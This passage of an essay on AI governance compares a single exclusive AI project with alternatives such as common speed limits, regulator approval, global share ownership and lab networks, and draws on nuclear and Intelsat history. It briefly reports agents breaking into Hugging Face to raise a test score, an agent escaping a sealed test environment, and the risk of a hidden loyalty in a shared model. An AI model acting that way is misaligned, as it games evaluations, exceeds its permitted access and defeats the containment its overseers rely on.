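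The government might argue instead that its project is safer. Suppose its project has a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and each rival has a 10 percent chance. This difference is a reason to stop the rivals, but people still haven't agreed to the 4 percent risk. The difference is also a reason for a safety standard rather than a monopoly, because a rival that cut its risk to 4 percent would deserve permission too.

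A more promising defence is that each extra project may add to the total risk, so running more than one might be too dangerous even if all were equally careful. This supports allowing only one project, but it doesn't show whose it should be. If a lifeboat has one seat left, a passenger with a gun has no better claim to it than anyone else. States could draw lots for the project, take turns running it or run it together.

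Developers in a race often say that if they stopped, somebody less careful would build the same thing. An exclusive project can't easily make this argument, because being exclusive means that it or its government can stop the others. It could only argue that its control would eventually fail and that it needed to finish first.

A hypocritical ban can still do good, because stopping some dangerous projects reduces the risk even if the enforcer continues its own. But the developers it stops can fairly ask why the enforcer is exempt, and they will probably look for ways around the ban.

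### The nuclear bargain

The world already has an unequal ban on a dangerous technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to have nuclear weapons and forbids them to all other members. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had detonated a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. A ban on every AI developer except the current leader would also give permission to whoever got there first.

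The other members received promises in return. Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (UNODA) recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that these negotiations must lead to disarmament, and in 2000 the five gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals (InDepthNews, 2026).

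Many of the others say they have had only part of this. At the treaty's review conference in April 2026, the New Agenda Coalition (2026), a group of six countries including Brazil, Ireland and South Africa, said the treaty had undeniably helped prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but that the five had failed to disarm. The much larger Non-Aligned Movement (2026) complained that its members still had no legally binding promise against nuclear attack. It added that extending the treaty had not given the five a right to keep their arsenals indefinitely. The conference's first draft agreement included a sentence to that effect, but the fourth did not, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference ended without adopting any version.

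Despite these complaints, nearly all of them have kept their side of the bargain. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, counts only one withdrawal in about fifty years, by North Korea, and finds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections. It is hard to know how much of this is due to the treaty, since countries that didn't want the bomb had less reason to refuse to sign. Statistical studies disagree about its effect, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

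It is also hard to tell how much the inequality matters. Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase other countries' support for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but that many other things affect their decisions. According to a summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, critics see no increase in support resulting from the deep cuts the United States and Russia have made in their arsenals. Some even fear that American disarmament would lead allies who rely on American protection to build their own bombs.

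The 2026 conference was the third in a row to fail, and *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) blames a regional dispute for each failure. In 2026 the main obstacle was a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iran's internationally inspected nuclear sites.

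That dispute was regional, but it was also about countries exempting themselves from rules they enforce on others, because two countries with nuclear weapons had used force against one without them. Many governments wanted the conference to express concern that the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections, had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Iran may well have broken the rules and still had a fair complaint about who was enforcing them. Over half a century, allowing only some countries to have nuclear weapons seems to have weakened countries' willingness to make new agreements more than their compliance with existing ones.

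A single AI project might not get even that much compliance. Countries chose to join the nuclear treaty and can leave it, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. An exclusive project would have to bind countries that refused. The five nuclear powers also restrain one another, whereas a single project would have no equal to restrain it.

Giving up nuclear weapons is also easier than giving up frontier AI. A country without nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power stations, but the same AI model might design drugs, write software and plan a war. Gibbons quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to releasing a general-purpose capability to the public. Countries without nuclear weapons have also kept some bargaining power, because several of them could build one if the treaty collapsed. If an AI project gained a decisive strategic advantage, the countries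 it had excluded could no longer threaten to catch up.

### What better procedure could and couldn't fix

Better procedure could remove many of the burdens. The government could give the researcher its reasons, a hearing before an independent tribunal, and paid work on making AI safe. It could compensate the company for its losses. India could have a vote on the limits, inspectors inside the project, a share of the benefits, and a date on which the ban would lapse unless members renewed it. The date matters because the promise to disarm had none. The New Agenda Coalition is now asking for deadlines and agreed ways to measure progress, more than fifty years after the treaty came into force.

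Other burdens would last as long as the project remained exclusive. If the researcher thought the project was using the wrong method, she couldn't try a better one unless its managers let her. If India lost a vote and stopped trusting the project, it still couldn't build its own system and would depend on one it didn't control. Everyone who had voted against the project would also bear the risk that its AI would kill them. A ban with no exemption would still leave the researcher without her old job and India without its own frontier AI, but it would treat every country alike and expose nobody to the project's risk.

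## What arrangements lie between one project and open competition?

Governments could slow AI developers without closing all but one. They could hold several companies to the same limits, for example, or let one company lead but sell its shares to people all over the world. These compromises would achieve little if the industry would end up with one project anyway.

### Is one project inevitable?

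Some supporters of a single project say one is inevitable, so governments should set up a good one soon. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be wise if a single project were inevitable, but they don't think it is.

Hadshar and Davidson argue that high training costs, which their critics often cite, favour fewer projects but not necessarily just one. A more worrying possibility, and one that greatly concerns them, is that an intelligence explosion gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage. They think a government could prevent this. Outsiders could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI. The government could also make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell other developers the weights of models that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more computation.

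If the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, its rivals could buy models that were a year behind. If AI sped up research until tenfold growth took only a month, they could buy models that were a month behind. The rule limits how much better the leader's AI can be, however fast AI improves, so in an intelligence explosion it would work better than a fixed delay. But it would give more groups access to dangerous weights, and it would fail if the leader hid its best model or had already become too powerful for the government to control.

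Finally, a government might take over AI for national security. Hadshar and Davidson reply that it could instead be heavily involved through defence contracts and partnerships. Events in 2026 partly support them. The Trump administration held back Anthropic and OpenAI models, under few rules according to Fortune (2026), but it didn't merge any companies. A worse scare might change that, and Hadshar and Davidson still consider a single project plausible.

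### Rivals accept common limits

The least centralised compromise leaves every developer in business but makes them all go slower. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

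He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the danger. Researchers can learn a lot from current models, so he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, with much the same access as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps needn't happen in that order, and Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately.

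*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators, control the pace of frontier development, and put "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, but it rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks.

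A fixed wait slows developers proportionally more as their development cycles get shorter. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen that cycle by at most 8 percent, and a 90-day wait by at most half. If AI shortened the cycle to a month, a 14-day wait could lengthen it by nearly half.

OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

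OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so a lower score is better. The measure suits pre-training, but much of a model's ability to carry out long tasks comes from later training. A company that had reached the limit might therefore keep making its model more dangerous without improving its score.

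The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI similarly wrote in 2023 that people around the world should set the bounds for AI democratically. It admitted then that it didn't know how to design a mechanism for this, and its proposal three years later still doesn't include one.

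Common limits could make survival much more likely if every leading developer accepted them. In Gan's model, they made three laboratories as safe as a monopoly. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sealed-off test environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". A common limit would have slowed its rivals too.

Limits that companies set for themselves do less well on legitimacy. The public seems to want a slower pace. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, found that 55 to 77 percent of American adults, depending on the poll, said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI went further in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), urging the companies to coordinate their pace. But neither the polls nor the letter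 gave the companies authority to set it. A limit that slows every company equally also tends to keep the leader in front, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it.

### The antitrust problem

American companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Because a joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a court might condemn it without asking whether it made anyone safer.

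Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, it has made no agreement and runs little legal risk, but it can't count on the others to pause. A contract between the companies would let them rely on each other, but it would also be evidence against them. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

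Companies may not be able to defend an agreement in court by promising that it will improve safety. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The Court refused to consider this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI companies, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with them. But a company's lawyers also have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages. Just Security reports that because the law is unclear, in-house lawyers won't even let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems.

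The law protects the public against the real danger that companies could use safety as an excuse to charge more and keep newcomers out. In Gan's model, the three laboratories choose the safe limit by maximising their joint profits, as a cartel does.

An earlier article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could promise to weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research instead of condemning it automatically. That would reassure companies, but state attorneys general could still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president approve agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power for medical supplies in 2020. However, using it for AI would give the president a lot of influence over the agreement.

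Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The limit would also have more legitimacy because elected legislators would have chosen it. Felstead considers such a law the least likely solution in the near term.

### Landemore and Tang's stag hunt

Even if an agreement is lawful, each member will be tempted to break it. Many commentators, including Axios, describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, an agreement needs an enforcer. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, argue that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

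They compare the race to a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag and eat for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. If any of them leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, and goes after the hare only for fear that somebody else will. In the AI race, the stag is progress slow enough to be safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

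The table gives invented payoffs for the United States and China, with the American payoff first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the US gets a payoff of 4 by also holding back and 3 by racing. If China races, the US gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. Each side therefore wants to do whatever the other does. They could get stuck racing, although both would be better off if they both held back.

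The US does better on average by holding back than by racing if it thinks the chance that China will hold back is more than two thirds. At 50 percent, racing is worth 2.5 on average and holding back is worth 2. At 80 percent, racing is worth 2.8 and holding back is worth 3.2. Anything that raised American confidence from 50 to 80 percent would therefore change the decision, even if nobody faced a penalty for racing.

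The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5. The US then does better by racing even if it is certain that China will hold back, because 5 is more than 4. China is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each. Better information about each other wouldn't help by itself. They would need a penalty for racing worth more than 1 on average. A penalty between 1 and 2 would turn the game back into a stag hunt, and one above 2 would make holding back the best choice whatever the other side did.

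Inspections could still help in a prisoner's dilemma if the two countries faced the same choice every year. A country that cheated would gain 1 in the first year. But if inspectors exposed it and the other country raced from then on, the cheater would get 2 instead of 4 every year after that. Cheating would mainly be tempting if a year's head start might win the race for good, which is what people fear from an intelligence explosion.

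#### Which game are they playing?

Which game a government faces depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. Suppose that racing alone is worth 6 if all goes well and 0 if it ends in catastrophe, and that the other payoffs stay the same. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one half values racing alone at 3 and is in a stag hunt. One that puts the chance at one sixth values it at 5 and is in a prisoner's dilemma.

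The two governments might disagree about the danger. If Washington alone thought it was small, Washington would race whatever Beijing did, and Beijing would then have to race too. President Trump's remark in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which Hendrix quotes, suggests that he puts a high value on the lead. By contrast, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries.

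The formal models also leave open whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team gains by taking slightly fewer precautions than it promised, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can end up either racing or pausing at some levels of risk, which is closer to a stag hunt. Landemore and Tang are probably right that some players would slow down if they trusted the rest. But their argument requires this to be true of every important player, since one that prefers to race can make cooperation fail for all of them.

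Trust also gets harder with more developers. Suppose that, as in the parable, one defector is enough to ruin the agreement, and each developer is 90 percent sure that each of the others will hold back. With two developers, that is well above the two thirds they need. With five, the chance that all four others hold back is 66 percent, just below that threshold. This is a reason to have few developers, though not to have only one.

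#### A witness everyone can believe

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between countries. American companies and officials argue against binding rules by saying that China would win if America slowed down. Ending the race between countries would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

Landemore and Tang's solution for both races is assurance, which requires verification and a witness whom all the players believe. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in could provide some of the verification, but the companies would engage them and define the risks they looked for. Landemore and Tang don't think these evaluators could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

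One proposal is a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. Organizers usually choose the members of such assemblies by lottery, as courts choose jurors. The members hear from experts, question them and discuss the matter before reaching a conclusion.

An assembly has some advantages as a witness. Its members don't own AI companies or need to win elections, and nobody can bribe them before the draw because nobody knows who they will be. It would also make a common limit more legitimate, because the girl in the Azerbaijani village would have the same chance of a seat as an American senator, although with 200 seats for 8 billion people that chance would be one in 40 million.

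That equality might make the great powers less likely to agree. If seats followed population, Americans would have about 8 of the 200 and Chinese people about 34. The US government might reject an assembly with so few Americans, and might also doubt that the Chinese members could speak freely. The assembly would still depend on technical inspectors to find out whether a data centre was secretly training a model. Its members would be better placed to judge how much risk is acceptable, which inspectors have no special right to decide.

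The one small trial of a worldwide assembly was the Global Assembly of 2021, in which 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world discussed climate change before that year's UN summit. Governments were free to ignore its conclusions. An AI assembly could work without power over governments in a true stag hunt, where each side prefers to hold back if the other does, because it would only have to persuade each side that the other was holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody would still have to punish cheats, because each side gains by cheating even if the other holds back.

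### A body that approves larger training runs

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that several projects could continue under a central body whose approval they would need before training significantly more capable AI. Companies would still choose their own methods and products. For example, the body might let developers use up to three times the effective compute of the last generation once they had shown that they could control that generation. A company that hurried to that limit would have to wait for approval to go further, so it would gain less by hurrying.

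Whether government review really limits developers depends on details such as what happens when the reviewer misses a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a framework under which the government's testing centre, CAISI, must evaluate models before release but can't block them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer can release the model anyway, so a company could benefit from submitting a model too complicated to evaluate in time. If the rules instead forbade training until the reviewer approved it, a delay would stop the developer from going ahead. That would be more cautious, but an understaffed reviewer might hold up safe models for months. The institute counts only about five frontier developers, so the government may be able to evaluate their models itself without waiting for a private assessment industry to grow.

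Legal penalties and control of chips would discourage American companies from defecting, but the regulator would have no power over foreign ones. By the survival standard, it would help most if the greatest danger came from American companies racing each other, or if the Chinese government had a similar regulator and the two accepted each other's inspections. Every American company would also depend on the same regulator's judgement, so if it missed a flaw, it could approve that flaw in all their models.

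A regulator with a mandate from Congress, published criteria and a right of appeal would be more legitimate than five chief executives. People abroad would still have no say in its decisions unless it gave them one. A president who could fire the regulator's members might use it to favour one company, which could lead to a single project that nobody had voted for.

### Shares for investors everywhere

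In Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, AGI belongs to companies in which people and governments anywhere can buy shares. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be only one such company or several, which would be close to the present situation.

In the single-company version, governments could subsidise the company and restrict its competitors' access to advanced chips. The company could also buy up its competitors, and the US government could agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. No country could own more than perhaps 20 percent of the company. The board and shareholders would decide which products to make. The host government, probably the American one, would still set safety rules and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

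Bostrom relies on property rights to make those promises last. Powerful people in many countries would own shares, so they would lose money if the US seized the company. The company could also put data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if the US broke its promises. Bostrom also mentions a system that would let a group of parties disable the hardware remotely.

These devices would restrain the American government more than a foreign rival. China could own a fifth of the company, take a fifth of the profits and still run its own project. Foreign investors may be less hostile than excluded rivals, but the model has no way to prevent them from running their own projects unless governments add their own limits.

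Its effect on survival is therefore hard to predict. Bostrom notes that if there were several companies, one that refused to build a harmful product might leave the profit to another, which is a reason to have one company or very few. A single company would have more freedom to wait, but its shareholders might object to giving up several years of profits.

Bostrom compares Gini coefficients, which measure inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that world share ownership has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a nationalised project and nobody else had any, it would be about 0.96. So open investment looks slightly more equal, even on generous assumptions about nationalisation. But both figures are extremely high, and the coefficient doesn't measure whether shareholders have any right to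 decide for everyone else. The richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth and would have correspondingly more votes.

Bostrom answers that poor people would have even less influence over most realistic alternatives, and that governments and charities could buy shares for them. He doubts that powerful countries would accept a more inclusive project, such as one run by the United Nations, or could set it up in time. The promises to investors also limit what voters can change. If Congress had promised not to single out AI companies for punitive taxes, it would have to break that promise to pass something like the Sanders bill.

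### A network of separate laboratories

In a 2023 article in the *Journal of Democracy*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a multilateral network of nonprofit laboratories supported by democratic governments. They would study how to control powerful AI and how to defend people against AI that had escaped control. The laboratories would cooperate but remain independent, so that the whole network wouldn't fail if a government captured one laboratory or one made a mistake. The network differs from a single project governed by several states, in which one organisation would do the training.

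Each laboratory in such a network would run its own research, but the member governments would need to set common rules on what it could build and what it had to share. Governments could enforce the rules by withdrawing money and chips, and the other laboratories would have the expertise to recognise a violation. But a government could take over a laboratory it hosted, and the other governments would then have to rely on their own AI to protect them.

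The network's effect on survival depends, as with any group of independent developers, on whether attack is easier than defence. Unless governments also limited private companies, the network would have to keep up with them and might become one more competitor. It would be harder for one leader to capture than a single national project, and its laboratories wouldn't answer to shareholders. But if only a few democracies joined, most of the world's people would have no part in it.

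### A merger near the end

Rivals could also compete for now and join forces only when the danger is greatest. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

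A late merger between American companies would keep the checks and new ideas that competition provides for most of the race, and give the leader more time at the end. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and nine months ahead of the next developer. If the nearest rival stops competing, the leader can pause for almost nine months instead of three. But if the next developer is Chinese and only four months behind, the leader gains one month. A late merger would therefore gain the leader little time unless China was far behind or had also agreed to slow down.

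It is also unclear what would hold a company to the promise. The company would judge for itself whether its rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and it would have to give up just when its own success was nearest. Its investors would have strong reasons to find fault with the rival. A merger has already proved difficult to arrange. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it approached Anthropic about merging, and Amodei declined.

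Companies might make a merger promise more credible by agreeing on a trigger early and letting an outside body decide when they had reached it. They would need antitrust approval in advance, since investigating a merger of the leading developers could use up more time than the merger was meant to save. The legitimacy problem would remain, because a private contract would create a monopoly when a monopoly was most dangerous, and people who had accepted competing companies might have no chance to object.

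### One trainer, many sellers

The most centralised of these compromises is a single project that does only pre-training and safety testing and leaves the rest to private companies. Hadshar and Davidson suggest it as a way to minimise a single project's power.

The project would decide when to train a larger model and whether it was safe to share, which would end the race in pre-training within its territory. The companies would still compete in later training, where they could add dangerous skills. The project could reduce that danger by letting them adapt models only on its own computers, where it could watch what they did and cut off their access. But it would then know a great deal about the companies' work and could put any of them out of business.

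Customers could choose which company to buy from, but every product would be built on the same original model. If someone in the project gave that model a hidden loyalty, it might survive in every company's product, in which case switching companies would not protect customers. However, the companies would have many outside experts examining the model, and some of them might notice the loyalty. The government would still need a ban and control of chips to keep other pre-training projects from starting, with the coercion those involve. The survival case for the arrangement would depend on how careful the project was, and the legitimacy case on whether people outside the project could control it.

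### Comparing the arrangements

Governments could combine several of these arrangements. For example, a regulator could approve training runs by companies with shareholders worldwide, while an international assembly monitored the regulator. Hadshar and Davidson think how well an arrangement is designed matters much more than whether it has one project or several. The table assumes a fairly competent version of each arrangement.

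| Arrangement | Who decides the pace | What stops defection | Survival | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common limits | Companies, or legislators if there is a statute | Inspections, trust and perhaps penalties | Good if every leading developer joins | Weak if companies set the limits, better under a statute |
| Approval of larger runs | A regulator | Legal penalties and control of chips | Good against a race at home, weak against one abroad | Fairly good at home if the regulator is independent |
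| Open global investment | Boards and shareholders, within the host government's rules | Investors' interests, but little stops a rival state | Uncertain without added limits | Wider ownership, but votes follow wealth |
| Network of laboratories | Member governments jointly | Loss of funding and chips, and scrutiny by the other laboratories | Good if defence is easier than attack | Better than one country, but leaves out non-members |
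| Late merger | The companies | Very little | Helps if the next rival is far behind | Weak, since a private deal creates a monopoly |
| Pre-training by one project | The project | A ban on other pre-training and control of chips | Depends on how careful the project is | Weak unless outsiders can control the project |

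## What happened when states tried to run a powerful technology jointly?

Several of these arrangements would need governments to share control of a technology in which one of them is ahead. Governments have tried to share communications satellites, particle physics and atomic energy. The efforts on satellites and physics went fairly well, but two attempts to share atomic energy, where the stakes were closest to those of frontier AI, went badly.

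### Britain's share of the bomb

Britain started a serious atomic bomb programme before the United States did, but it had more urgent wartime uses for its resources. It eventually paused the programme and joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner, sending its experts to work there (Zaidi and Dafoe 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, set the terms in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). The two countries would not use the bomb against each other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it. So on paper, Britain could veto American use of the bomb. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the work and allocate scarce materials.

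Britain had only a limited right to know how to build an atomic bomb. Scientists working on the same research problems would share everything, but sharing the design and operation of the large production plants needed special arrangements approved by the joint committee. Because the US was paying most of the cost, Churchill let the president decide what Britain would get from any atomic industry after the war.

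In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later. American officials then found they had no authenticated copy of the 1944 agreement and had to ask the British for a photocopy. Few British politicians knew much about the arrangements either. Herbert Morrison, a former minister, told Parliament that the War Cabinet was never informed of the 1943 agreement, though Churchill pointed to a telegram he had sent to the Cabinet (Hansard, 1954).

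Most members of Congress knew nothing about these promises when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the bill originally offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. Under the version President Truman signed, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian information, could carry the death penalty. The Act made no exception for Britain, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Members of Congress were furious when they learned of the British veto in 1947, and Britain gave it up in January 1948. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed a little sharing again, but close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

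Britain had made its contribution before the bomb existed, and had little left to bargain with once the Americans had one. All the plants were on American soil, and the two leaders who made the promises had told hardly anyone about them. A public treaty ratified by the Senate might have lasted longer. But a junior partner in an AI project would be in a similar position if it sent its researchers and chips to the US in exchange for a private assurance from the president.

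### A plan to own the dangerous parts together

In 1946 the US government was considering whether to give up its monopoly on the atomic bomb. That March, a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after the officials who led the work. They thought a treaty banning the bomb would fail even with inspectors, because if every country had its own uranium plants, the inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for.

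The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority would mine uranium, make material that could be used in bombs, and do research on atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work under licence, such as running certain kinds of power reactor. Any national uranium mine would therefore be illegal, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owners intended. The Authority would also spread its plants over several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and plants of their own to seize.

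The plan needed a clear line between dangerous and safe work. The advisers hoped to draw it partly by "denaturing" nuclear fuel, which meant adding another form of uranium or plutonium so that the fuel would still work in a reactor but be hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe say the idea was speculative even then, and later experience hasn't confirmed it.

The advisers left most of the order of steps to negotiation. They expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years anyway, so they thought the US would be giving up something it couldn't keep. They also reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay in the US during the transition, leaving the country "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed halfway, but this was unlikely to reassure Soviet leaders.

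#### Who would go first?

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the UN. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council. The US would stop making bombs only once the controls and punishments were working. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* calls enforcement Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe add that he gave private companies a bigger role in mining and wanted a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step.

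Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban. The Security Council veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

Both governments had good reasons not to go first. If the plan collapsed after the survey but before disarmament, the Americans would know where the Soviet uranium was and would still have their bombs. Disarming first would have left the Americans without bombs if the plan collapsed, while the Soviets might have been building some in secret. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that Baruch was asking the Soviets to show their only two cards before the US decided whether to go on playing.

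The veto probably mattered less than the amount of debate about it suggested. Wallace and other critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond as they liked, including by going to war, regardless of the Security Council's rules.

At the end of December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the UN never adopted the proposals because the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials had expected.

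Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and were quarrelling over Europe and Iran. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have revealed Soviet military weaknesses. By the middle of 1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. So we can't tell from this case whether a fairer order of steps would have saved the plan. It does show that an arrangement can look safe for everyone once it is running and still be unacceptable because of what each side must give up while it is being set up.

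This history also gives some reason for hope. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had officially offered to hand the technology to an international body. Before the war, hardly anyone would have thought that possible.

### Intelsat

In September 1961 President Kennedy told the UN that the US would propose a system of satellites to connect the world by telephone, radio and television. Pelton (2025), in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry*, presents this as part of Kennedy's response to Soviet power in missiles and space. The Soviets had better rockets at first, but American companies made much better satellites. In 1963 the American Syncom 2 became the first satellite to relay messages from an orbit that kept pace with the Earth's rotation. Three satellites in such orbits could serve most of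 the world.

The US couldn't do much with a communications satellite on its own, though. A call from New York to Paris needed a ground station in France and the cooperation of the French government, which ran the telephones there. American officials first considered separate deals with each country, but the Europeans negotiated as a group and insisted on an international organisation.

Intelsat began in August 1964 under an interim agreement. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) refers to a "single" global system. Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The US, represented by a private company called Comsat, had 61 percent, Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each. Comsat also managed the system.

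Under a simple majority rule, the US could have decided everything. Important matters, such as budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, therefore required 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. In 1964 the US had 61 of the 100 votes, so a proposal needed 73.5. The other members could not pass anything the US opposed, but the US needed 12.5 of their 39 votes. Britain and France together could supply them, and Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Australia could block a proposal if they all refused. For some urgent decisions, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 after 60 days of deadlock.

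New members' quotas came out of every existing member's share, but newcomers could hold no more than 17 percent in total. The American share could therefore fall no lower than about 50.6 percent, still a majority.

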